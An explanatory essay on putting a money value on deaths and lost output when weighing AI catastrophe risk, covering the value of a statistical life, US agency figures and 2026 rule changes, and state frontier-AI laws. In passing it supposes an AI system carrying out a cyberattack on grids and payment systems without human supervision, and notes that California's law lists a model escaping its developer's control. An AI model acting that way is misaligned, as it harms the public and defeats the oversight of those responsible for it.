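# Putting a Money Value on Mass Deaths and Economic Collapse in Cost-Benefit Analysis of AI

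## What it means to price a catastrophe

Cost-benefit analysis compares a policy's total costs and total benefits in money. Governments use it to decide on rules such as emission limits for power stations. Economists and philosophers have recently begun to apply it to artificial intelligence, where the harm in question may be an event that kills thousands or even billions of people, or shuts down the power and payment systems an economy runs on. Such events have no market price, so analysts have to estimate one from its components.

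When an analyst puts $10 million on a death, the figure comes from willingness to pay, the most that people would give up to avoid a risk. Economists add up what each person in a large group would pay for a small cut in their own risk of dying, where the cuts together avoid one expected death. They call the total the value of a statistical life (VSL). A VSL of $10 million does not mean that anyone would sell their life for that sum, or that a court should award it.

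### How governments weigh costs and benefits

A 1981 executive order from President Reagan required US agencies to consider the costs and benefits of major regulations, according to OPB's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026). Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough* traces the present requirement to President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the President's executive office, oversees the agencies' cost-benefit work.

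An agency writes a regulatory impact analysis, usually called an impact assessment elsewhere. OMB's primer for agencies, *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, sets out the steps. The agency first explains the need for the rule. It then defines a baseline, the world without the rule, and chooses how many years to look ahead. Next, it lists alternative rules and works out the consequences of each. Finally, it quantifies those consequences, converts the quantities into money, discounts future values, and addresses the effects it could not quantify.

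A rule's benefit depends on the baseline, which is what would happen without the rule. Harm that would happen even with the rule doesn't count toward the benefit.

The first step, establishing the need for a rule, often rests on an externality, a cost that one party's actions impose on others without compensation. A firm that runs a turbine does not bear the full cost of the lung disease it causes among its neighbours. The same reasoning extends fairly easily to AI. A developer whose model helped to cause a pandemic would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage, so its own interest in preventing one is much weaker than everyone else's.

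### What happens to a harm with no price

A recent US rule shows how regulators can estimate a rule's effects without putting a money value on all of them. In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finalized new limits on nitrogen oxide emissions from gas turbines. EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) estimates that by 2032 the rule will cover 237 new turbines, raise costs for 12 of them and cut yearly emissions by 15 to 296 tons. The agency estimated the compliance costs in dollars but did not put a dollar value on the health effects for people downwind.

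EPA used to put a money value on health benefits. Utility Dive reported that the agency had expected the proposed version of the rule to cost $166 million and bring net benefits of up to $340 million, partly through better public health. For the final version, EPA declined to price those health benefits, saying that its past practice had often given the public "a false sense of precision". Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* quotes and disputes this reason. According to Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped From EPA Assessments*, EPA head Lee Zeldin answered critics by saying that the agency would still consider lives saved when it set limits.

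In remarks that Newsday carried, Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method for putting a money value on health risks, called a zero value for expected lives saved "unprecedented". Great Lakes Now said that in cost-benefit analysis, an impact without a money value "doesn't exist".

Executive Order 12866 tells agencies to weigh effects that are hard to quantify as well. OMB's *Draft Circular A-4* (2023), whose final version the Trump administration rescinded in January 2025, warned that the option with the largest net benefits in money may not be the best one for society when important effects have not been given a money value. But when some effects have dollar values and others are only described in words, an official will probably base the decision on the dollar values.

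EPA's worry about precision applies much more strongly to AI catastrophes, because nobody can estimate their probability as well as epidemiologists can estimate the effects of soot. Still, an analyst can give a range for an uncertain number. Leaving the number out counts the catastrophe as zero in the total, which is a very bad estimate.

### The calculation

The benefit of a policy that makes a catastrophe less likely is:

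**benefit = reduction in probability × (deaths × value per death + lost output), discounted to today**

or, in symbols,

B = Δp × (N × V + Y) ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here Δp is how much the policy lowers the probability of the event over a stated period. N is the number of people the event would kill, and V is the value per death, usually the VSL. Y is lost output, the fall in goods and services produced, which most analysts measure by gross domestic product (GDP). The discount rate r is the yearly rate at which analysts mark down future costs and benefits to today's value, and t is the number of years until the benefit arrives.

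To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a country faces a 2% chance, over the next ten years, of an event that would kill 200,000 of its people and cost it $1 trillion in output. A policy costing $8 billion today would reduce that chance to 1.5%. We value each death at $10 million, use a 3% discount rate and, to be cautious, assume the whole benefit arrives at the end of the ten years.

| Step | With deaths priced | With deaths left blank |
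|---|---|---|
| Loss if the event happens | $2 trillion + $1 trillion = $3 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Times the reduction in probability (0.005) | $15 billion | $5 billion |
| Discounted for ten years at 3% | $11.2 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Less the cost of the policy ($8 billion) | +$3.2 billion | −$4.3 billion |

The right-hand column repeats the turbine problem. The policy and the danger are the same in both columns, but the answer changes because the right-hand column leaves out one term.

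The formula has three somewhat questionable features. First, it multiplies deaths by a constant, so the two-hundred-thousandth death is valued the same as the first, whether the deaths occur in one week or over a century. Second, it adds the value of the deaths to lost output, which is valid only if the two terms do not cover the same loss. An analyst who includes the future earnings of the dead in Y may already have counted them in V. Third, it treats the catastrophe as a single event of known size. A real analysis would consider small, medium and enormous catastrophes, multiply the deaths in each by its probability, and add the results to get expected deaths.

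Percentages also cause confusion. The policy in the example lowers the risk by half a percentage point, which is a quarter of the original risk, and only the first figure belongs in the formula. If an advocate says that a measure "cuts the risk by 25%", readers can't calculate its benefit without knowing the original risk.

### The price of an event and the value of making it less likely

In the example, the catastrophe has a price of $3 trillion, which is about 270 times the $11.2 billion that the country should pay at most for the policy. People confuse these two kinds of figure fairly often, usually by comparing the full cost of a disaster with the modest budget of a programme that might have helped to prevent it.

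The price of an event is the total loss if it happens. Economists can add it up afterwards, when they know who died and which factories closed. By then no policy can lower the probability of that event, so the price is useful mainly for decisions about the next one. The value of a risk reduction is the amount worth paying for it beforehand, when nobody knows whether the event will happen or whom it would kill. This value is always a fraction of the price, because a policy can at most eliminate the risk, and most policies reduce it only slightly.

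In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley use an estimate by the economists Cutler and Summers that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, which is an event price. They suppose that a set of measures would lower the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points. Multiplying the two gives $32 billion, the most that the country should pay each year for those measures. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so the yearly risk is around 1% and the measures would have to remove a fifth of it. Shulman and Thornley think this "seems easily achievable". That is their judgement rather than a finding, and it is the step a sceptic should question. The conclusion would change little if the $16 trillion were out by a third, but the measures would be worth nothing if they did not reduce the risk.

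The reduction in probability is even less certain for AI, because there are no past events from which to estimate the starting risk. Analysts who distrust every estimate of the reduction can instead calculate how large it would have to be to repay the cost, a method called break-even analysis.

### Welfare and GDP

The two terms inside the brackets measure different things. Welfare is how well off people are by their own judgment, and economists measure it by willingness to pay. Net benefits in a regulatory analysis are meant as a guide to welfare, and OMB described them as an indication of which option does most for society. GDP is the market value of what a country produces in a year. It was not designed to account for the death of a retired person, which barely changes production and raises output per head.

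An analyst who looked only at GDP would miss most of what people would have paid to avoid the deaths in the example. Suppose all 200,000 of the dead had been workers who each produced $100,000 a year. Their deaths would reduce GDP by $20 billion a year, or $400 billion over twenty years before discounting. Valued at the VSL, the same deaths come to $2 trillion.

GDP also misleads about physical destruction. Rebuilding a wrecked power station adds to GDP, but the loss of the old station does not directly subtract from it. So the formula uses lost output as a proxy for what survivors lose when there is less to buy and less work available. Lost output is a serviceable proxy, and economists can at least observe it.

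### Two kinds of harm

Some AI-related catastrophes would do most of their damage through deaths, and others mostly through lost output. Two scenarios will serve for the two.

The first is an engineered pandemic, in which a small group uses AI to help make a pathogen that spreads easily and kills a large share of those it infects. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to cause mass casualties with biological agents but, according to Shulman and Thornley, lacked the technology and expertise. An AI model that could stand in for a team of experienced biologists would remove part of that obstacle. Shulman and Thornley see no strong reason why a laboratory-made disease could not be both very contagious and very deadly. They cite a 2008 survey of participants at a conference on global catastrophes, whose median answer was a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic kills at least a billion people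 before 2100. The survey is old, and people who attend such conferences are not a random sample, but even a probability a hundred times lower would mean an expected death toll of a million.

The second is a cyberattack that an AI system carries out without human supervision. It breaks into the networks of grid operators, or of the firms that settle payments between banks, and keeps them down for weeks. Factories stop and shops cannot take cards. Some people die in hospitals and unheated homes, but the larger loss is in output. If such an attack killed 500 people and cost $300 billion in output, the deaths, valued at $10 million each, would make up less than 2% of the total price.

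Both cases can involve deaths and economic losses. Covid-19 closed businesses as well as killing people, and a long enough outage would kill enough people to change the estimate of the total loss.

### Deaths and dollars in recent laws

American states have recently begun to write both kinds of harm into law. In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The incident must also involve one of the types of event listed in the law. One is expert-level help in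 creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, which covers the pandemic scenario. Another is a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, which covers the other scenario. The list also includes a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act originally used a different test, 100 or more people or at least $1 billion of damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amending bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced this with California's wording, and a law firm's note, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, confirms that the new definition became law. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, as JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding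 AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reported. The engrossed bill, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same thresholds as California's law, more than 50 people or more than $1 billion, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the enacted definition as "virtually identical" to the other two. The Illinois law and the amended New York law both take effect on 1 January 2027.

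These numbers trigger duties for large developers, who must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and must report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Legislators were defining the events they wanted companies to plan for, and the definitions don't assign a money value to a death.

The thresholds in SB 53 are a poor guide to the dollar value of a life. Dividing a billion dollars by 50 people gives $20 million each, which is not far from the values that agencies use. But an earlier version of the bill, in a California State Assembly committee analysis, set the line at more than 100 people with the same billion dollars, which gives $10 million each. The implied value doubled between drafts, though legislators probably hadn't changed their view of what a life is worth. The definition also treats a serious injury the same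 as a death.

The thresholds for deaths and property damage are not added together, so an incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither. The dollar threshold covers property, so on a plain reading, a payments outage that halted $10 billion of trade but involved no damage or theft might not meet it. New York's law also expressly excludes falls in share value. The definition treats an incident that kills 51 people the same as one that kills 5 billion.

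## The value of a statistical life

The $10 million per death in the worked example was a round number, though not far from the values that US agencies use. To see where such a number comes from, take 10,000 people who each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year from some hazard. Each would pay $1,000 to be rid of it. Together they would pay $10 million, and with the hazard gone there would be, on average, one death fewer among them. Dividing one person's payment by the risk it removes gives the same answer:

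**VSL = $1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10 million**

*Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) defines the VSL as the marginal rate of substitution between wealth and the probability of survival, or the rate at which people will give up money for a slightly better chance of staying alive. This rate applies to small changes in risk and can be badly wrong for large ones.

The VSL measures what people would pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. Each of the 10,000 people in the example is buying a little safety without knowing which of them the hazard would have killed. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* warns that the VSL does not measure what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. A government may therefore spend far more than $10 million to rescue one trapped miner without contradicting the VSL.

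EPA found the term "value of a statistical life" (VSL) troublesome and proposed replacing it with "value of mortality risk reduction", reported in dollars per "micro-risk", a one-in-a-million chance of dying. A VSL of $10 million would become $10 per micro-risk, which sounds less like a price on a person. The theory, the data and the resulting benefits would all stay the same.

### The older method: lost earnings

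Economists once commonly valued a death at the earnings the person would otherwise have made, an approach called the human-capital method. Courts still use something like it when they compensate a victim's family. The human-capital method gives much lower values than willingness to pay.

*HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026), the yearly list of standard values from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), gives the US median wage as $24.43 an hour. A full-time worker on that wage earns about $51,000 a year. If she dies at 40 and would have worked until 65, she loses about $1.27 million in earnings, or $885,000 after discounting at 3%. The central VSL in the same document is $14.1 million, roughly 16 times the discounted figure.

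| | Lost earnings | VSL |
|---|---|---|
| Worker aged 40 on the median wage | $885,000 | $14.1 million |
| Retired person aged 75 | $0 | $14.1 million |
| 200,000 deaths of workers like the first | $177 billion | $2.8 trillion |

Like GDP, lost earnings don't capture the deaths of retired people, which is why most economists stopped using them to measure welfare. An analyst who also counted saved pension payments could even find a net benefit from a pandemic that killed only pensioners. People who care for relatives without pay also have no earnings to lose, so the method leaves out their deaths too.

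The VSL is larger than lifetime earnings because people want to be alive for reasons other than their pay. Martin and Pindyck report that estimates are usually between 3 and 10 times average lifetime income or consumption. The HHS figure of $14.1 million is within that range, at about six times the $2.3 million that a 45-year career on the median wage brings in before discounting.

### Wages and surveys

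Small reductions in the risk of death have no market price of their own, so economists have to infer their value, and they have mostly used wages to do it. Suppose a roofer and a warehouse worker have the same schooling, experience and hours, but the roofer's yearly chance of dying at work is higher by 1 in 10,000 and he earns $1,000 more. If the extra pay compensates him for the danger, his VSL is $1,000 divided by 1/10,000, or $10 million. Real studies compare thousands of workers and use statistical methods to separate the effect of danger on pay from the effects of education, industry and other factors.

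The main weakness of wage studies is that the extra pay in dangerous jobs may not be compensation for the risk of death. Dangerous jobs also tend to be dirty, noisy or remote, and an employer may be paying extra for any of these. Researchers often know the death rate for a whole industry but not for the particular job, and workers may not know the job's rate either. The economist J. Paul Leigh, two of whose papers from the 1980s produced some of the highest estimates on record, argued in 1995 that the apparent link between pay and danger was spurious and came from poor risk data and badly specified equations. Most economists in the field don't go that far. But even a perfect wage study would only describe people of working age who had agreed to take a risky job, and they are likely to mind danger less than other people do.

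Surveys avoid some of the problems with wage studies. A researcher describes a risk and asks what respondents would pay to reduce it. The sample can include the old, the sick and people without jobs, and the risk can be one that no labour market covers, such as an engineered pathogen. The main weaknesses are that respondents don't actually pay and that people are bad at thinking about tiny probabilities. Someone may offer $500 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000 and the same $500 to remove a risk twice as large. The first answer implies a VSL of $5 million and the second $2.5 million, so the result depends partly on the size of the risk the researcher chose.

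Estimates of the value of a statistical life vary widely. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024) lists the 26 estimates behind the agency's figure, 21 from wages and five from surveys. In 2022 dollars, they range from $1.34 million to $30.23 million. The wage estimates average $11.7 million and the survey estimates $6.2 million. Moore and Viscusi produced estimates of $5.6 million and $16.35 million in the same year. Kniesner and Leeth found $1.34 million for the United States, $7.39 million for Australia and $17.02 million for Japan. The Japanese estimate is about 13 times the American one, a gap that is probably too large to reflect only a difference in how much workers valued their safety.

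EPA fitted a curve to the 26 estimates and took its mean, $10.7 million. The standard deviation is $7.2 million. All the studies date from 1974 to 1991, and EPA concedes that they may reflect "obsolete preferences for risk and income". An analyst should therefore treat any VSL as uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction. This uncertainty is a fairly minor problem for AI catastrophes, since published estimates of their probability differ by much more.

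### The values that governments use

The US Department of Transportation has kept the longest public series of values for a statistical life. Its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) set the value at $9.1 million for 2012, and the department has since adjusted that figure for prices and real incomes. The current figure is in its online *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), last updated with effect from March 2026. The Department of Homeland Security, which would deal with many of the events at issue here, uses Transportation's method, as Houser and Sunstein (2024) explain in *Best Practices for the Treatment of a Statistical Life*. The Department of Health and Human Services starts from its own literature review, with a mid-point of $9.0 million at 2013 prices and incomes.

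| US agency | Value per statistical life | Dollars of |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Transportation | $14.2 million | 2025 |
| HHS, for deaths avoided in 2026 | $14.1 million (range $6.6 million to $21.5 million) | 2025 |
| Department of Homeland Security, as of May 2024 | $12.5 million | 2022 |
| EPA | $10.7 million | 2022 |

EPA's figure looks low partly because the agency has updated it only for inflation and leaves analysts to add income growth. With income growth included, an EPA white paper (EPA 2016) put the value at $9.7 million for 2013, slightly above the Department of Transportation's $9.2 million for the same year.

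Values outside the United States tend to be lower. A review for the Government of Canada (2009) recommended about 6.5 million Canadian dollars. In 2012 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recommended a base value of $3 million for its members and $3.6 million for the European Union, both in 2005 dollars. The UK Treasury's Green Book, the government's manual for appraising policies, calls the measure the "value of a prevented fatality", and it has been roughly £2 million in recent years. Higher American incomes explain only part of the gap between the US and Europe. The choice of method probably explains much of the rest, because the OECD and the British government have relied on surveys, while US agencies have relied mostly on wages.

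### What changed in the United States in 2026

The American VSL has changed little apart from yearly updates, but agencies have made larger changes in where they apply it. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2025* (Kearsley, 2025) gives a VSL of $13.6 million in 2024 dollars, and HHS now uses $14.1 million in 2025 dollars.

With the turbine rule, EPA stopped putting a dollar value on deaths and illnesses from fine particles and ozone. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) described the change as "tucked into" a routine review that the Clean Air Act requires every eight years. EPA objected to the false precision of single numbers and to its own use of a national average benefit per ton of pollution, which ignores that a ton does more harm upwind of a city than in a desert. It also listed mortality valuation, meaning the VSL, among many sources of uncertainty. The agency says it will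 resume assigning dollar values once it trusts the modelling.

Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, replied that EPA's software already produced ranges as well as single numbers, and that compliance costs are uncertain too. EPA discussed cost uncertainty in about six lines and kept reporting costs in dollars. The turbine rule relaxes the limit for some large, efficient turbines, which burn less gas but emit more nitrogen oxides. Even more oddly, EPA estimated a net saving for their owners of $53 million to $106 million at a 3% discount rate, but put no dollar value on the extra pollution.

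In public guidance last updated on 26 January 2026, EPA still tells analysts to use a VSL of $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, adjusted to the year of the analysis, whenever they value reduced risks of death. But it has stopped using the VSL for the two pollutants that had produced most of the measured benefits of its air rules.

### Growth in income

People buy more safety as they get richer, so the VSL rises over time. How fast it rises depends on its income elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. HHS uses 1.0. EPA has used a range of 0.08 to 1.0, with a central estimate of 0.4.

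At ordinary growth rates, VSLs based on different income elasticities diverge slowly. HHS expects real earnings to grow by 1.117% a year, so its VSL reaches $15.6 million in 2035. If that growth continues to 2050, the VSL would be about $18.4 million with an elasticity of 1, compared with $15.7 million with an elasticity of 0.4.

The choice of income elasticity would matter much more if AI made people a lot richer. If incomes doubled, the HHS value of a statistical life (VSL) would double to $28.2 million with an elasticity of 1.0, but would rise to only $18.6 million with an elasticity of 0.4. An analyst who assumes that AI will bring enormous growth but prices deaths at today's VSL is inconsistent and probably understates the benefit of safety measures.

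EPA's science advisers accepted this adjustment for growth over time but rejected one for income differences among people living now. A rule that saves lives in a poor county gets the same VSL as one that saves lives in a rich county.

### Age and years of life

A flat VSL puts the same value on every death, even though people killed at 20 lose more years of life than people killed at 80. The alternative, the value of a statistical life-year, applies the same idea to one year of remaining life.

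HHS derives the value of a statistical life year by dividing the VSL, $14.1 million, by the discounted remaining life expectancy of a 40-year-old American, who can expect to live another 40.7 years. Discounted at 3%, those years come to 23.1, so the value per year is about $611,000. At 7%, they come to 13.7, and the value per year rises to $1.03 million.

If one pandemic kills 100,000 people with ten years left to live and another kills 100,000 people with fifty years left, each costs $1.41 trillion under a flat VSL. With life-years at a 3% discount rate, the first costs about $520 billion and the second about $1.57 trillion. Covid-19 was closer to the first case, and the 1918 influenza, which killed many young adults, was closer to the second.

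The two methods would give similar totals for an event that killed people regardless of age, because the average American is about 40 and HHS based its life-year value on a 40-year-old. Age matters for AI-related events mainly when some groups are more likely to die than others, as with a pathogen that spares the young or a power cut that kills people on home ventilators.

Some wage studies find that the VSL rises to middle age and then falls, while others find that it keeps rising or find no pattern. Because the evidence is mixed, EPA does not recommend using life-years. Political pressure has also interfered, in both directions. When EPA considered a lower value for the elderly in 2003, AARP, the lobby for older Americans, protested, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *EPA to Re-Brand Mortality Risk Reduction*.

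In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to value the death of anyone under 18 at twice the adult figure, or up to about $26 million. It withdrew the policy on 24 February 2026, partly because of the risk of lawsuits, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. Power 107's *Federal agency strikes Biden-era value of children's lives* reported that Peter Feldman, a commissioner who had opposed the policy, said the rest of the federal government used one value for all ages. The policy also had the awkward result that the value assigned to a person's death fell by about $13 million when they turned 18. About a fifth of Americans are under 18, so the policy would have raised the total value assigned to deaths in a catastrophe that killed people regardless of age by about a fifth.

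Survivors may also suffer lasting illness. HHS values this loss using the quality-adjusted life-year, which counts a year in poor health as a fraction of a year in good health. It values each quality-adjusted life-year at $726,000 with a 3% discount rate. If a pandemic reduced the quality of life of a million survivors by a tenth for five years, that would add roughly $360 billion in losses before discounting.

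### Dreaded deaths

People fear some ways of dying more than others. In a 2010 white paper, EPA proposed a "cancer differential", the extra amount people would pay to avoid dying of cancer rather than in an accident. This extra amount might reflect both dread and the long illness before death. EPA thought the evidence was strong enough to justify a premium, but its current default value still does not include one.

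An engineered pandemic would seem to qualify for a similar premium. EPA lists eight features of a risk that affect how people perceive it, including whether the risk is voluntary, natural, familiar and controllable. A disease that someone designed with the help of an AI model would be involuntary, man-made, new and hard to control. With a base value of $10 million per death, an illustrative premium of 50% would raise the cost of 200,000 deaths from $2 trillion to $3 trillion.

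The evidence doesn't yet support any particular number. Studies generally find that voluntariness, control and responsibility affect what people will pay for safety, but EPA reports no consensus on the size of the effect or even its direction. Its science advisers would let analysts adjust their main estimates only for income growth and for the delay between a policy and the deaths it prevents. All other adjustments would go in sensitivity analyses, which show how the answer changes under other assumptions. Dread seems to belong there too. An analyst who wants a dread premium should also keep it separate from any premium for the number of people killed at once, since a frightened survey respondent may be thinking of both.

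### Whose lives count

How foreign deaths are counted changes the total more than any of these adjustments. The table uses a hypothetical pandemic that kills a million people, 40,000 of them in the United States, roughly the American share of the world's population. The other victims have, on average, a fifth of American income, and each American death is valued at the HHS figure of $14.1 million. The right-hand column shows what a policy would be worth, before discounting, if it made the pandemic one percentage point less likely.

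| Whose deaths count | Value per foreign death | Price of the event | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans only | $0 | $0.56 trillion | $5.6 billion |
| Everyone, scaled by income (elasticity 1.0) | $2.8 million | $3.3 trillion | $33 billion |
| Everyone, scaled by income (elasticity 0.4) | $7.4 million | $7.7 trillion | $77 billion |
| Everyone, at the American value | $14.1 million | $14.1 trillion | $141 billion |

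To scale by income, the analyst multiplies the American VSL by the ratio of incomes raised to the power of the elasticity. For people with a fifth of the American income, an elasticity of 1.0 gives a fifth of the American VSL, while 0.4 gives 0.2^0.4, or about 0.53 of it. The choice of elasticity made little difference to American values in 2050, but here using 0.4 instead of 1.0 more than doubles the total. A policy costing $20 billion fails the cost-benefit test if only Americans are counted, but passes easily under the assumptions in every other row.

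There is a reasonable case for counting only nationals, since cost-benefit analysis tests whether a policy is worth its cost to the people who pay for it, and American taxpayers are paying. US agencies have sometimes taken this approach. According to Resources for the Future, the first Trump administration left the global benefits of cutting greenhouse gases out of the main estimates for its power-plant rule. But many taxpayers do care about foreigners. EPA notes that people often pay more when a measure protects others as well as themselves, and the theory doesn't limit that concern to fellow citizens. The case is also weaker when the country doing the counting is the source of the danger. If a model built in California helps someone start a pandemic, the foreign deaths are an externality, just as lung disease downwind of a turbine is.

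Scaling the value of a statistical life by income follows from basing it on willingness to pay. This makes good sense when a poor country is spending its own money, because a government that spent $14.1 million per death avoided would have to give up clinics and clean water that its citizens want more. It makes much less sense when a rich country is deciding how much risk to impose on a poor one, because willingness to pay depends on ability to pay. A Malawian who would pay less than a Californian to avoid a risk does not want to live any less. American agencies refuse to scale by income within the United States, and it is not obvious why they should do so between countries.

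An analyst who values all lives equally must still choose the value. The bottom row uses the American VSL for everyone. The analyst could instead give every victim the average of the income-scaled values, about $3.3 million, and the million deaths would again cost $3.3 trillion. Each American death would then be valued at less than a quarter of the HHS figure, and no American agency is likely to accept that.

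Counting only nationals also creates a practical problem. If every government does so, none pays for the benefit to foreigners, so the world spends too little even by the standard of what people would pay for their own safety. In the example, the US government would reject any policy costing more than $5.6 billion, although people across the world would together pay $33 billion for it. Shulman and Thornley nevertheless count only the risk to US citizens when they calculate what the US government should spend. This leaves out most of the deaths in a global catastrophe, so their estimate is low for anyone who thinks that foreign lives count.

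## When the risk is too large for a fixed price per life

Economists infer the VSL from small payments to avoid small risks. Scaling those payments up in proportion to the risk is reasonable for other risks of about the same size, but for much larger risks it soon produces sums that nobody could pay.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) puts average American consumption in 2023 at $56,000 a year. At a fixed price per unit of risk, a woman who consumes that much and has a VSL of $10 million would pay $1,000, about a week's consumption, to remove a 0.01% chance of dying. To remove a 1% chance, she would pay $100,000, nearly two years' consumption, which she could perhaps manage over several decades. To remove a 50% chance, she would have to pay $5 million, or 89 years' consumption, which is more than she will ever have.

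The same thing happens when the calculation covers a whole country. The current HHS VSL of $14.1 million, multiplied by about 340 million Americans, comes to $4,800 trillion. Jones puts GDP at around $85,000 per person, or about $29 trillion, so the lives of all Americans would be valued at about 166 years of national output. A VSL of $10 million still gives 118 years. Martin and Pindyck warn that a total of this kind can easily exceed the present value of everything a country will produce over the next 40 years.

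The VSL is a marginal value, reliable only for small changes in risk, so the $4.8 quadrillion is useful only as an intermediate figure that the analyst then multiplies by a small probability.

### The formula

Suppose a person has wealth w and a probability p of dying this year. If she lives, her utility (how good the outcome is for her) is u(w). If she dies it is v(w), which can depend on her wealth because she may care what her heirs receive. Her expected utility is:

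EU = (1 − p)u(w) + p·v(w)

Now lower her risk by a tiny amount, dp, and take away just enough money, dw, to leave her expected utility unchanged. She gains [u(w) − v(w)]dp from the extra safety. She loses [(1 − p)u′(w) + p·v′(w)]dw from the payment, where u′(w) is the extra utility that one more dollar brings her if she lives and v′(w) is the extra utility it brings if she dies. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives:

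**VSL = dw/dp = [u(w) − v(w)] / [(1 − p)u′(w) + p·v′(w)]**

The numerator is the utility she would lose by dying, and the denominator is the expected value of a dollar to her before she knows whether she will live. The units of utility cancel, leaving dollars. When p is close to zero, the denominator reduces to u′(w). Martin and Pindyck evaluate the VSL there because the people in most empirical studies faced very low risks.

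### The "dead anyway" effect

Most people value a dollar more if they will be alive to spend it, so u′(w) is larger than v′(w). As p rises, the denominator gives more weight to v′(w) and shrinks, so the VSL rises. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, call this the "dead-anyway" effect. A person who will probably die has little use for the money she would save by not buying safety. Someone with a fatal disease may rationally spend nearly all her money on a small chance of a cure.

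The effect is counterintuitive in Russian roulette. Most people would pay more to remove the only bullet from a six-chamber gun than to reduce the number of bullets from four to three. Pratt and Zeckhauser argue that a rational player should pay more in the second case, since with three bullets left he has an even chance of dying anyway.

The formula also limits the size of this effect, which is largest when money is worthless to the dead. In that case, v′(w) is zero and the VSL equals its low-risk value divided by (1 − p). A starting risk of 1% raises the VSL by about 1%, a risk of 10% raises it by 11%, and a risk of 50% doubles it. An event that kills everyone comes close to this case because no heirs survive to inherit. But for the risks that analysts usually consider, the correction is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the VSL itself.

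*The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002) objects that Pratt and Zeckhauser's explanation assumes people cannot buy annuities or life insurance. The criticism is fair for ordinary risks, because these products let people move money between the outcome in which they live and the one in which they die. It matters less for a global catastrophe, because no insurer would be left to pay.

### Running out of money

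A second effect, which Pratt and Zeckhauser call the "high-payment" effect, works in the opposite direction. As a person spends more on safety, she has less money left, so each remaining dollar matters more to her and she becomes less willing to spend the next one. In their example, a community near a toxic waste dump might pay $1 million to eliminate a tenth of an expected death, but a typical resident who faced the entire 10% risk alone would be unlikely to spend that much to remove it.

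In one worked example, a person has 50 units of wealth and a 25% chance of dying, and she would pay 15.7 units to cut that risk to 18.75%. The formula gives a VSL of about 321 units at her starting wealth and risk. Multiplying this fixed price by the 6.25-percentage-point reduction gives about 20 units, which overstates what she would pay by more than a quarter.

Either effect can outweigh the other. With the same utility function, a person facing certain death would pay about 48 of her 50 units for a one-in-four chance of living. If 100 people each faced a 1% risk instead, they would pay about 64 units in total to cut it by a quarter, although the expected number of lives saved is the same. If the risk were cut by only a tenth, the person facing certain death would pay more than the hundred people combined, about 42 units compared with 26.

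Pratt and Zeckhauser don't think a government should copy the doomed person's spending. She will probably never use the money she gives up, but other people need the money a government spends. Pratt and Zeckhauser would instead ask what people would choose before knowing who was rich and who was in danger, which removes the dead-anyway effect. When a catastrophe threatens everyone about equally, the public is already fairly close to that position. But the public also has to pay, and no richer outsider can cover the bill, so the high-payment effect remains.

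### The value of a life at gunpoint

In *Valuing Life as an Asset, as a Statistic and at Gunpoint*, Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour (2018) estimated both the VSL and what they call the gunpoint value, the amount a person would pay to escape certain death. They built a model in which people choose how much to consume, invest and spend on their health, and fitted it to survey data on 8,378 Americans from 2013. The average VSL was $8.35 million, and the average gunpoint value was $447,000.

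In the model, a person at gunpoint pays all she can, which is her savings plus the present value of her future income, minus what she needs for bare subsistence and to look after her health. The VSL is about 19 times larger than this amount because it takes the rate people would pay to avoid a small risk and applies it to certain death. The average person would pay $37,000 to avoid an increase in risk that cut her expected remaining life from 35.3 years to 30.3, and $406,000 to avoid one that cut it to five. The larger sum is nine tenths of what she would pay at gunpoint, so there is very little more she could pay to avoid an even greater risk.

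The journal version of Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour (2022) estimates a VSL of $4.98 million and a gunpoint value of $251,000. Both figures are 40% to 45% lower than in the working paper, which suggests that neither dollar amount is very reliable. The ratio of the VSL to the gunpoint value changed little, from about 19 in the working paper to about 20 in the journal version.

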